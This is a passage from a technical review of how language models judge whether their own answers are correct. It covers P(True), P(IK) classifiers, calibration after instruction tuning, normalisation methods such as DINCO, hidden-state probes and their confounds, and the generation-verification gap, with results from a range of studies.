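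They then dropped the list and showed the model one answer at a time, asking whether it was true or false. Half the answers were correct, and the rest were wrong options picked at random. The 52B model was again well calibrated, except that it was overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. This format needs no list of options, so it also works for an answer the model wrote itself.

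### The prompt and the score

For the question about Australia's capital, the basic prompt would look like this:

```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Proposed Answer: Sydney
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The program reads the probabilities the model gives to A and B as the next token, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Later papers usually divide the probability of A by the sum of the two, as verifiers do with "Yes" and "No". If the model gives 0.24 to A, 0.56 to B and the rest to other tokens, P(True) is 0.24/0.80, or 0.3. The model has to read the question and answer only once, but the method needs access to token probabilities.

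Kadavath and colleagues compared three versions:

1. The basic prompt, preceded by six solved examples that were the same for every task. They call this "zero-shot" because the examples don't come from the task in question.
2. A prompt that also lists five of the model's own samples, drawn at a temperature of 1, before asking about one of them. For the third president of the United States, the list might have Jefferson twice and Monroe, Adams and Washington once each. The model sees the rival answers and how often each came up.
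3. The same prompt with twenty examples from the task itself in place of the six fixed ones. This version is called 20-shot, and it requires some graded answers to similar questions.

The six fixed examples were the first that the team tried, and they made no attempt to improve them.

### Results on five tasks

Three of the tasks have short answers: trivia questions from TriviaQA, arithmetic, and Lambada, in which the model supplies a missing word in a passage. The other two, the GSM8K word problems and the programming problems in HumanEval, need longer answers.

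Zero-shot scores were poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. The 52B model's scores still noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones, but they could not be used as probabilities. In arithmetic, almost every answer scored above 0.5, so withholding answers that scored below 0.5 would have removed very few.

Examples from the task improved calibration much more than AUROC. A likely reason is that twenty graded answers show the model how often answers to such questions are right, which helps it set the general level of its scores, but contain little information about whether the next answer is right.

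Showing the model other samples improved the scores significantly on all three short-answer tasks, but helped less with GSM8K and HumanEval. Disagreement between short answers is easy to see and usually means that at least one is wrong. But two programs can look quite different and both work, and the larger models often wrote varied correct solutions to the same HumanEval problem.

The 20-shot version with comparison samples had the best Brier score on every task. For the 52B model, answers with P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than its answers overall. This gap widened with model size, which Kadavath and colleagues took as a sign that the ability to check answers was improving faster than the ability to produce them. Brier scores alone would not have shown this, because small models got almost everything wrong on the hard tasks, and a model that is right 2% of the time can get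 an excellent Brier score of 0.02 by giving every answer a P(True) of 0.

### Why a model's own samples are harder to judge

The wrong options in the true-or-false test were written by people and picked at random, and many were probably easy to reject. A model's own wrong answers tend to be ones it rates as plausible, since it seldom samples an answer to which it gives a low probability. It has to tell these from right answers using much the same knowledge that produced them.

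Kadavath and colleagues found support for this explanation when they had models judge samples from models of other sizes. Samples from smaller models were easier to classify, whatever the size of the judge. The models are unlikely to have been favouring their own samples, because a pretrained model has no explicit way to tell text it wrote from text someone else supplied.

### What further training does to the score

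The exception in the 2022 experiments was a model tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people prefer. Its probabilities were far too extreme. Scaling with a temperature of 2.5, which turns a two-option probability of 0.99 into 0.86, largely repaired its calibration on three evaluations. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might do damage that temperature scaling could not undo. They did not test P(True) on the tuned model's own samples.

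*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six open models. Each model was asked for P(True) on all four options for every MMLU question, so exactly a quarter of the answers were right. The tuned models in this table used their normal chat format.

| Model | ECE, pretrained | ECE, tuned | Brier, pretrained | Brier, tuned |
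|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.233 | 0.193 | 0.224 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.113 | 0.099 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.214 | 0.173 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.194 | 0.142 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.655 | 0.188 | 0.652 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.318 | 0.180 | 0.317 |

Tuning made both measures worse for every model. A scorer that gives every option 0.25 would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.1875. Of the tuned models, only Llama 3.1 70B had a better Brier score than that, and only slightly. The tuned Gemma 3 4B came close to 0.75, the Brier score it would have got by calling every option true. Before tuning, Gemma 3 4B had the lowest ECE of the six, but its Brier score was no better than the constant scorer's, so its scores contained almost no information about which option was right.

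The chat format also marks which text came from the user and which from the model, information that the pretrained models of 2022 did not have. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier reply. When the answer appeared as the model's own, P(True) was 0.16 higher on average and ECE was about 0.10 higher. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with about half the increase in confidence, and the open models also showed it on GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

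In the MMLU test, the experimenters had inserted all four options into the model's reply, so the bias depends on where the answer appears, not on whether the model wrote it. It is therefore a separate problem from the difficulty a model has in judging its own samples. Presenting the model's answer as if the user had supplied it reduces overconfidence without retraining. It is less clear whether this also helps to rank answers, because the comparison used ECE, Brier scores and average confidence.

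In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) propose a theory of why pretraining produces calibration and later training disturbs it. If a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer to questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability to other answers would improve its prediction of text, which is what pretraining rewards. Pretraining should therefore remove such errors where the correction is easy to learn. Reinforcement learning has a different objective and gives no such guarantee. The researchers tested models of 0.5B to 70B parameters, measuring confidence by how often sampled answers agreed in meaning. Pretrained models that answered directly were reliably calibrated, but instruction-tuned models and pretrained models that reasoned step by step before answering were not. The theory also predicts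 the failure with step-by-step reasoning, because a model can't easily predict its answer before working it out.

Training can restore some of the lost calibration. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state a confidence p after its answer. The reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, so, as with the Brier score, the best probability to report is the honest one. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Guo and colleagues concluded from the model's internal activations that training had sharpened an existing confidence signal. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about open-ended answers. Even before being trained to do so, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B could largely predict how another model would grade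 their responses, and 160 training examples were enough to improve their calibration.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, often trying alternatives and revisiting earlier steps. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them with ordinary instruction-tuned versions. The models stated their confidence in words and percentages, so the results bear on P(True) only indirectly. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 percentage points less accurate than GLM-4 but had a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). The benefit seems to come from the reasoning itself, since ordinary models also improved when examples in the prompt led them to explore alternatives.

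The difference looks smaller for P(True). Xia and colleagues found little difference between instruction-tuned and reasoning models on short factual questions, probably because such questions need little reasoning. More reasoning can also worsen calibration. In *Beyond Calibration*, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on logic problems was substantially less well calibrated after it solved them than before.

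### Normalising over alternatives

A model may call an answer likely simply because the prompt mentions it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this suggestibility. A model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990, even though he can't have been born in both years. To test the idea, Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3-8B score ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The ten scores tended to add up to more on questions that the model got wrong.

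Their method, DINCO, uses the excess to correct the score. The model generates several alternatives to its answer, called distractors, and gives P(True) for each in a separate prompt. The separation matters because a model that sees all the candidates together can make its percentages add up to 100 by simple arithmetic, which would hide the inconsistency. The normalised score for answer a is

N(a) = P(a) / max(1, P(a) + Σ w(d) · P(d))

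where P is P(True) and the sum runs over the distractors d. The weight w(d) is there to avoid double counting. A small separate model, trained to detect whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, lowers the weight of a distractor that repeats another one or is compatible with the answer. Suppose the model gives 0.6 to 1980, 0.6 to 1990 and 0.3 to 1985, all with full weight. The total is 1.5, so the score for 1980 falls from 0.6 to 0.4. If the total is below 1, the score stays as it was.

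DINCO then averages N(a) with the share of sampled answers that agree with a. If one sample in five says 1980, the final score is (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3. The experiments used five distractors and five samples.

| Score | TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B: ECE | AUROC | SimpleQA, GPT-4.1: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| P(True), normalised | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
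| Agreement among samples | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |

SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models. GPT-4.1's plain P(True) on these questions was too high by more than half on average, and normalising removed most of that error. The combination did better than either part alone on both tests. DINCO also reduced ECE from 0.433 to 0.076 on individual claims in biographies written by Qwen3-8B.

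Normalising also spreads the scores out. Qwen3-8B's P(True) values were so bunched near 1 that about a third of pairs of answers had identical scores. Any cut-off that accepted some answers would also have accepted about a quarter of the wrong ones. With DINCO, almost every answer had a different score, so a system could set the cut-off to accept almost any share of the answers.

For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, the plain probability of the answer's wording ranked answers slightly better than DINCO did, with an AUROC of 0.800, but it was much worse calibrated. Without access to token probabilities, Wang and Stengel-Eskin had to use the percentages the model stated, and DINCO's AUROC for GPT-4.1 fell to 0.605. Normalising also relies on the model assigning too much confidence to the alternatives. If the model is highly confident in a misconception and assigns almost no confidence to any rival answer,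 the total is about 1 and the wrong answer keeps its high score.

### Choosing among clusters of answers

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, went back to lettered multiple choice, the format in which pretrained models had been so well calibrated, and built the options from the model's own samples. The method has four steps:

1. Produce the answer to be scored at temperature zero, and sample eight more at a temperature of 0.5.
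2. Group the answers by meaning, using a small model that detects implication and contradiction.
3. Write a multiple-choice question with one option for each group, and add "None of the above".
4. Take the probability of the letter for the first answer's group as its score.

With Qwen2.5-32B, AUROC was 0.940 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.890 for plain P(True). On Natural Questions (real questions that people typed into a search engine), it was 0.850, compared with 0.785. The gains were larger where P(True) was weak. For Gemma 3 12B, AUROC rose from 0.737 to 0.930 on TriviaQA and from 0.609 to 0.843 on Natural Questions. Brier scores improved for all seven models on both datasets; for Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA, the score fell from 0.117 to 0.084. Using two extra samples instead of eight still gave most of the benefit, with Qwen2.5-32B reaching an AUROC of 0.933 on TriviaQA and 0.840 on Natural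 Questions.

Grouping is essential because paraphrases of a right answer otherwise become separate options and split its probability. When Cao and colleagues listed the raw samples as options, Qwen2.5-32B's AUROC fell to 0.874 and 0.741, worse than plain P(True).

This probably explains part of a conflict with Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*. They also had models choose among their own samples, in this case four, and scored the chosen answer by the probability of its letter. They removed duplicates but did not group answers by meaning. For GPT-4.1 and the small model Ministral-3-3B, this method was the worst form of self-evaluation in five of six comparisons. Cao and colleagues also used different models, the pretrained versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, so their results don't show that the method works as well on models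 tuned for chat.

Both teams used "None of the above", which had done so much harm in 2022. Kapikiran and colleagues used its probability only as a sign of doubt and never let the model choose it. In one method they subtracted this probability from P(True). In the other they used it as the score in place of the letter's probability, with a lower value meaning more confidence. Adding the option raised AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons. A model can underuse the option and still give it more probability when all the candidates are wrong than when one is right, which is enough for ranking answers.

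### Where self-verification helps

An extra prompt is worthwhile only if it adds information to the probabilities the model already computed while answering. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this on five small open models and two multiple-choice sets, ARC-Challenge (difficult science questions) and TruthfulQA. Each model chose the option whose text had the highest average log-probability per token, then gave P(True) for its choice. Phalod compared P(True) with two scores that need no second prompt, one based on the average log-probabilities and the other on the summed log-probabilities.

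On ARC-Challenge, P(True) succeeded most clearly with Qwen2.5-7B, the largest Qwen model. Its AUROC was 0.886, against 0.555 for the average and 0.753 for the sum. With errors kept to 10%, the model could answer 46% of the questions using P(True) and 33% using the sum. On TruthfulQA, the sum did better than P(True), with an AUROC of 0.742 against 0.667. At the same 10% error rate, the model could answer 12% of the questions using the sum but only 0.3% using P(True). The sum sometimes picks a different option from the average, so the two scores did not always apply to the same answer.

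The other models varied widely. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on TruthfulQA, rewording the prompt as an audit raised AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.363 on the same questions, so it usually gave its wrong answers higher scores than its right ones. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged its answers on ARC-Challenge no better than chance. This is weak evidence about reasoning models in normal use, because the test read the verdict from the first token, before the model could reason. The model also answered only 28% of the questions correctly, barely better than chance.

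Phalod suggests that a model may detect a fragile chain of reasoning but miss a fluent falsehood. This fits TruthfulQA's design, since a model that has learned a misconception is likely both to give it as an answer and to judge it true when asked. But the two sets differ in many other ways, and Kapikiran and colleagues found the opposite pattern for GPT-4.1. Its P(True) for its own answers had a higher AUROC on TruthfulQA (0.708) than on MMLU (0.622) or medical entrance exams (0.639).

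Model size does not reliably predict how well a model judges its own answers either. In 2022, larger models were generally better at this. Kapikiran and colleagues later compared five models from 3 billion parameters up to GPT-4.1, each with its best method of self-evaluation. Accuracy rose steadily with size, but AUROC did not, and the most accurate model did not have the highest AUROC on any of the three sets. On MMLU, plain P(True) separated right from wrong answers slightly better for Ministral-3-3B (0.669) than for GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 got 56% of the questions right and Ministral 35%. GPT-4.1 is not necessarily the worse judge, because a stronger model avoids the obvious mistakes, so its wrong answers are harder to detect.

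## Can a classifier learn when a model will be right?

P(True) depends on the model's own verdict, whose quality varies with the model, the prompt and the subject. A correctness classifier instead learns from graded answers. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues built one that uses only the question to predict P(IK), the chance that the model will answer correctly.

### Training P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues first trained the model to state its confidence in answering as a percentage. They hoped examples in the prompt would then help on unfamiliar tasks, but early experiments showed no major gains. They switched to a value head, an extra output layer that turns the model's activations into a single probability and is independent of the logits used to predict text.

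For each question, the model wrote 30 answers at a temperature of 1. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training set received 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". With cross-entropy, the loss on this question when the head gives probability p is

−20 · log p − 10 · log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest where 20/p = 10/(1 − p), which gives p = 2/3, the share of samples that were right. The 30 yes-or-no labels therefore act as one soft label of 0.67. That label is noisy because a model with a true success rate of 2/3 can easily get from 15 to 25 of 30 samples right. The team found that unusually large training batches were important for learning from such labels.

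The team trained the whole model along with the head. The head gives a score at every token, but the team trained it only at the last token of the question and read the score there.

The AI researcher Owain Evans pointed out that these labels are poor evidence of knowledge when a question has many valid answers. If a question asks for a composite number between 1 and 100 (one divisible by something other than 1 and itself), a model that picks at random gets a measured P(IK) of about 0.75 without knowing what "composite" means, because about three quarters of those numbers are composite. The labels still measure how often the model succeeds, which is what a system needs to decide whether to release an answer.

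### Transfer to new tasks

The team trained one 52B classifier on TriviaQA alone and another on four tasks: TriviaQA, arithmetic, Lambada and writing Python functions. Neither was trained on GSM8K. In these results, a question counts as known if the model gets it right in more than half of its samples.

| Task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on TriviaQA | Brier, trained on four tasks |
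|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The large gain on Lambada came from training on Lambada itself. GSM8K is the only test of the second classifier on a task it had not seen in training. The AUROC there rose from 0.624 to 0.752, so more varied training helped with transfer.

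Calibration transferred poorly. The classifier trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the classifier trained on arithmetic. On Lambada it gave low scores to almost everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by scoring every question 0.5. Its errors on new tasks were mostly underconfident. On GSM8K, training on four tasks improved calibration but left the classifier overconfident. The GSM8K Brier scores also look better than they should, because the model failed most of those problems.

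### Sources and hints

The classifiers were trained on questions without source material, but their scores rose when the prompt included a relevant article. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the 52B model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. Across TriviaQA, short articles raised the average score more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

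A source can also mislead a model, and a good forecast should then be lower. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 8B answered 71% of trivia questions correctly without a source and 89% with a correct one. Its accuracy fell to 36% when the source contained a wrong answer in place of the right one, and to 58% when the source was about something else.

Kadavath and colleagues tested how good and bad hints for GSM8K problems affect P(IK). Good hints raised it, and showing more of the hint generally raised it further. Bad hints, taken from the model's own reasoning in failed attempts, partly fooled the classifier but gave lower scores than good hints. Hints written for a different problem lowered P(IK). The classifier trained on four tasks responded to hints more consistently than the one trained on trivia.

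### Finetuning on a thousand graded answers

P(IK) can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, because it doesn't see the answer. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained classifiers that read both. They worked with Llama 2 and Mistral models of 7B and 13B parameters and compared three designs:

- **Probe:** a small network reads the last layer's activations, and the language model stays frozen.
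- **LoRA:** the same small network, but LoRA finetuning also adjusts the language model, so the activations themselves can change.
- **LoRA + Prompt:** the model is asked whether the answer is correct, and training adjusts the added parameters so that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" fit the grades. This is P(True) with training.

The training data were about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets, and the main test was MMLU, in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form without the options. During finetuning, a penalty kept the model's text predictions close to the original model's. Removing the penalty raised ECE from 0.108 to 0.299 but hardly changed AUROC.

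LoRA + Prompt worked best. The frozen probe beat prompting on multiple-choice questions, but good results on open-ended questions required changing the model's activations. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the untrained methods and worked almost as well as 20,000. The gains slowed after about 5,000.

The untrained methods had different weaknesses. When Kapoor and colleagues prompted models for a true-or-false verdict or a percentage, calibration was poor and did not improve with more capable models. AUROC improved a little, but even the best prompted model ranked its answers less well than the weakest finetuned one. Agreement among ten samples could be well calibrated but was weak at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about prompting today's models.

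The finetuned scores transferred to new subjects. The training data contained almost nothing from the social sciences, yet LoRA + Prompt did about as well on them as on other subjects. It also transferred between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Transfer from multiple-choice to open-ended questions was harder, and the frozen probe failed at it.

The researchers also tried 62 easy programming problems, a type of task not in the training data. For Mistral 7B, AUROC rose from 0.662 with plain prompting to 0.851, and ECE fell from 0.702 to 0.214. For Llama 2 7B, AUROC rose from 0.569 to 0.800, but ECE worsened from 0.410 to 0.464. Llama's AUROC is imprecise because the model solved only two of the 62 problems (3.2%).

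A classifier could do fairly well by learning which topics a model tends to get wrong, without assessing the answer. To test this, Kapoor and colleagues kept the original grades but replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones, so that only the question could help predict the grade. The resulting classifier did about as well as the frozen probe, but much worse than LoRA + Prompt trained on the real answers. These classifiers therefore learn partly from how hard the question is and partly from how well the answer matches it. The team also found that a finetuned classifier can score answers from a different model.

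A study with 181 participants then tested whether people use the scores. Each person answered multiple-choice questions with help from Mistral 7B and saw its answer with a confidence score. People followed the model more often when a calibrated score was high and less often when it was low. They mostly ignored random scores. The benefit was largest for the weakest participants and did not show up clearly in average accuracy. Only about 20 participants saw each version of the display. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, so they could work out how reliable the model was without using the scores, which people usually can't do in practice.

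### Reading the hidden states

At every layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. A hidden-state probe leaves the model unchanged and predicts correctness from these numbers. To train one, researchers choose a layer and a token, record the hidden state h for many graded answers, and fit weights w and a bias b so that

p = σ(w · h + b)

predicts the grades. This is a linear probe, and some probes add a further layer. Because the model computes its hidden states anyway, the score costs almost nothing extra.

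Probes that read the hidden state at the end of the question are a recent counterpart of P(IK). Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (*No Answer Needed*, 2025) trained such probes on trivia questions, using models with 7B to 70B parameters. The probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, better than the models' stated confidence did.

Forecasting is harder for models that reason at length. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict whether GPT-OSS-20B's majority answer over five samples would be right on mathematics problems. As the reasoning setting went from low to high, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A probe with an extra layer still reached 0.76 on the high setting, so part of the drop may come from the first probe being linear. A longer chain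 of reasoning may also leave more of the outcome undecided at the point where the probe is applied.

Probes on the same hidden states predicted how hard people find a problem better than how often the model solves it. On competition problems, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. Even so, by using the probes' predictions to choose a model for each problem, Lugoloobi and colleagues matched the accuracy of the best single model on MATH at up to 70% lower cost.

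Probes still do worse on datasets they weren't trained on. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 4B with nine medical question datasets and five reading comprehension datasets. When probes were tested on a different dataset of the same kind, average AUROC fell from 0.624 to 0.558 in medicine and from 0.759 to 0.709 in reading comprehension. Probes trained on one kind and tested on the other did no better than chance.

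Training on eight medical sets and testing on the ninth raised AUROC to 0.627. Using only 250 of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state raised it to 0.689 with the best selection method. But 250 numbers picked at random gave 0.678, so most of the gain came from making the probe simpler, which leaves it less able to fit quirks of its training data.

### Checking answers during reasoning

A reasoning model often states several answers on the way to its final one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to judge these intermediate answers as follows:

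1. Split the reasoning wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" signal a new attempt.
2. Have another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extract the answer from each part and grade it.
3. Record the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each part.
4. Train a small network to predict the grade, with no more than 1,000 problems per dataset.

The probes worked well on new problems from the dataset they were trained on. AUROC was generally above 0.7 and exceeded 0.9 for a 32B model on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. ECE was usually 0.10 or less. In many cases a linear probe was enough. A probe could also predict, less accurately, whether the model's next answer would be right before the model stated it.

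Here too, ranking transferred better than calibration. For an 8B model, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.83 on GSM8K, as high as that of a probe trained on GSM8K. On AIME, its AUROC was 0.76, slightly below the 0.80 of a probe trained on AIME, but its ECE was 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the AIME probe. A probe trained on logic puzzles had an AUROC of 0.81 and an ECE of 0.31 on AIME. On the two easier mathematics sets, it ranked answers less well than probes trained on those sets. The AIME test had only 30 problems, so the AIME figures are rough.

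Zhang and colleagues used the scores to stop the 8B model once it had reached an answer that was probably right. On MATH, stopping at the first answer scored above 0.85 saved about 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. For similar token use, stopping after a fixed number of answers got about 82.5% right, compared with 87.4% using the probe. The thresholds depend on calibration, so a developer would probably have to reset them for a new kind of problem.

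Using a probe to repair reasoning has been less successful. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, had Qwen3 models pause and write questions about their partial solutions. A probe used the hidden states before and after each question to predict whether the solution would end up correct, with Brier scores from 0.157 for the 1.7B model to 0.121 for the 14B model. When the lowest predicted chance of success was 0.6 or less, a second model, usually a copy of the first, answered one of the questions, and the first model rewrote the doubtful step. The rewriting was as likely to make a correct solution wrong as to fix a wrong one.

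### Are probes only detecting difficulty or length?

A probe may succeed by recognising hard questions or long answers, without detecting whether the reasoning is sound. The choice of test questions can also make it easy to predict when the model will be right. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a test that mixes easy questions about events before a model's training ended with questions about later events. A probe can do well on this test by detecting mentions of 2025. The paper argues that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats a classifier using features of the prompt, such as its length, subject and keywords.

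The advantage over such baselines is often small. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models on hard mathematics. For the 8B model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for a classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) used a stronger baseline that combined the prompt, the answer, token probabilities and agreement among samples. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding hidden states raised AUROC by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The gain was only 0.004 when the model had to recall the standard codes for security weaknesses and attack techniques. The baseline was already close to perfect on that task, so there was little room for improvement.

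The most direct test compares right and wrong answers to the same question, which keeps difficulty constant. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6B model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The questions were synthetic logic problems in which a statement is true, false or unknown. A probe read the first 48 tokens of each solution, and Kirin excluded solutions that stated an answer within those tokens. Because all the excerpts were the same length, the probe couldn't directly use the length of the finished solution.

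When Kirin tested the probe on 1,164 new questions, it did about as well as a baseline that combined token confidence with six facts about each question, including the length of its prompt and the number of logical steps needed. The probe had an AUROC of 0.683 and the baseline 0.681. Combining them gave 0.734, an improvement small enough to be due to chance. In an earlier test against token confidence alone, the probe had scored 0.758 and token confidence 0.515.

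In 73 pairs, each with a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe still scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Question difficulty therefore can't fully explain the probe's performance on this model and task.

The probe still seems to have relied indirectly on length, by picking up early signs that the model would reach an answer quickly. In a larger set of 237 pairs from the same questions, the wrong solution usually stated its answer sooner than the right one. The probe chose correctly in 76% of the pairs where the wrong solution answered sooner, but in only 52% of the others. The signs were also visible in the text, since a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens chose correctly in 75% of the 73 pairs. The probe was right in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and 57% on another version of Ouro,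 neither clearly better than guessing.

Kirin also found that the grades can be misleading. In an early GSM8K experiment that limited solutions to 224 tokens, about 61% were graded correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94% of the solutions that gave a readable answer were correct. Many of the earlier solutions had been labelled wrong only because the model reached the token limit, so a probe trained on those labels would partly learn to predict which solutions are long.

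Even a calibrated probe can miss most of a model's errors. Subhnil and colleagues ran rollouts from points along each wrong solution to test whether the model could still have recovered. For the 8B model, the probe gave a score of at least 0.5 to 47% of the wrong solutions that remained recoverable throughout, and to 81% of those in which one step had made recovery impossible. These wrong solutions hardly affected overall calibration because most of the model's solutions were right. No single probe found the step that made recovery impossible more accurately than a rule that used only the solution's length and guessed a step near the end.

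## Does a model judge its own answers better than another model would?

A model that has given a wrong answer may still detect the mistake when it checks the answer, because recognising a wrong answer can be easier than producing a right one. But another model may be just as able to detect the mistake and less likely to make it too, so it could be the better judge.

### Why checking can be easier than answering

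Checking a finished Sudoku grid is easier than solving the puzzle, because it only requires looking at each row, column and box rather than searching through many possibilities. Facts can't be checked this way, but a person who can't recall a name may still recognise it in a list. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) suggests that something similar holds for language models. A model only has to choose between "true" and "false" to verify a fact, but it has to get a whole sequence of tokens right to state one.

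Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it as the improvement that comes from reweighting a generator's answers by a verifier's scores. In the simplest case the verifier either accepts or rejects each answer, and

gap = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all the answers

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of its attempts, and its own check accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Of all attempts, 32% are right and accepted, and 18% are wrong and accepted. So 64% of the accepted answers are right, and the gap between that and the original 40% is 24 percentage points. The gap is zero if the check accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Song and colleagues also divide the gap by the room left for improvement (here 0.24/0.60, or 0.4), because a model that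 is already right 99% of the time can gain only one percentage point.

Their experiments used pretrained Llama, Qwen and Yi models from 2023 and 2024. In mathematics, the smallest models gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions. With some checking methods, the relative gap grew steadily as pretraining compute increased. When the task was to retrieve information, most of the models could not improve on their own answers at all.

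Davidson and colleagues found that models can verify facts better than they can state them, but only at certain stages of learning. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and finetuned eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. With more training the gap usually closed, though never in the small Phi-4 Mini. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the gap reopened because the models' ability to state the old facts declined faster than their ability to verify them.

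The same stages appear in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers asked both models about lottery numbers, basketball scores and stock index prices from 2002 to 2024, assuming that the web covers some of these subjects more than others and recent years best. The models could neither state nor verify facts that had little coverage. They could verify but not state facts with somewhat more coverage, and could do both for facts with plenty. More reasoning did not close the gap between verifying facts and stating them.

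For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. When someone proposed a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people propose different scores and one is right, the model should accept only the right score in about 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88), only the wrong score in about 2%, and both or neither in the rest.

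The researchers supplied those wrong scores. Models are worse at judging their own samples, so 70% is probably too high an estimate for self-checking. Two other results from the same paper support this. When asked which song held a given place in the music charts, the models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that place in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten. When the researchers finetuned the open models on a changed version of an invented fact, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one as true.

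### Knowledge of the world and knowledge of oneself

A model can do all of this without knowing anything about itself. To reject "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, a checker needs to know about Australia, and any model with that knowledge can do it. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues distinguished between P(True), which is about the world, and P(IK), which is about the model. But they also pointed out that a classifier could predict P(IK) just by learning which questions are hard in general.

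A model would have an advantage in judging itself if it had privileged access, meaning information about its own state that an outside observer lacks. The usual test takes a record of one model's behaviour and trains both that model and a different one on it. Since both learn from the same evidence, a better result for the first model suggests privileged access.

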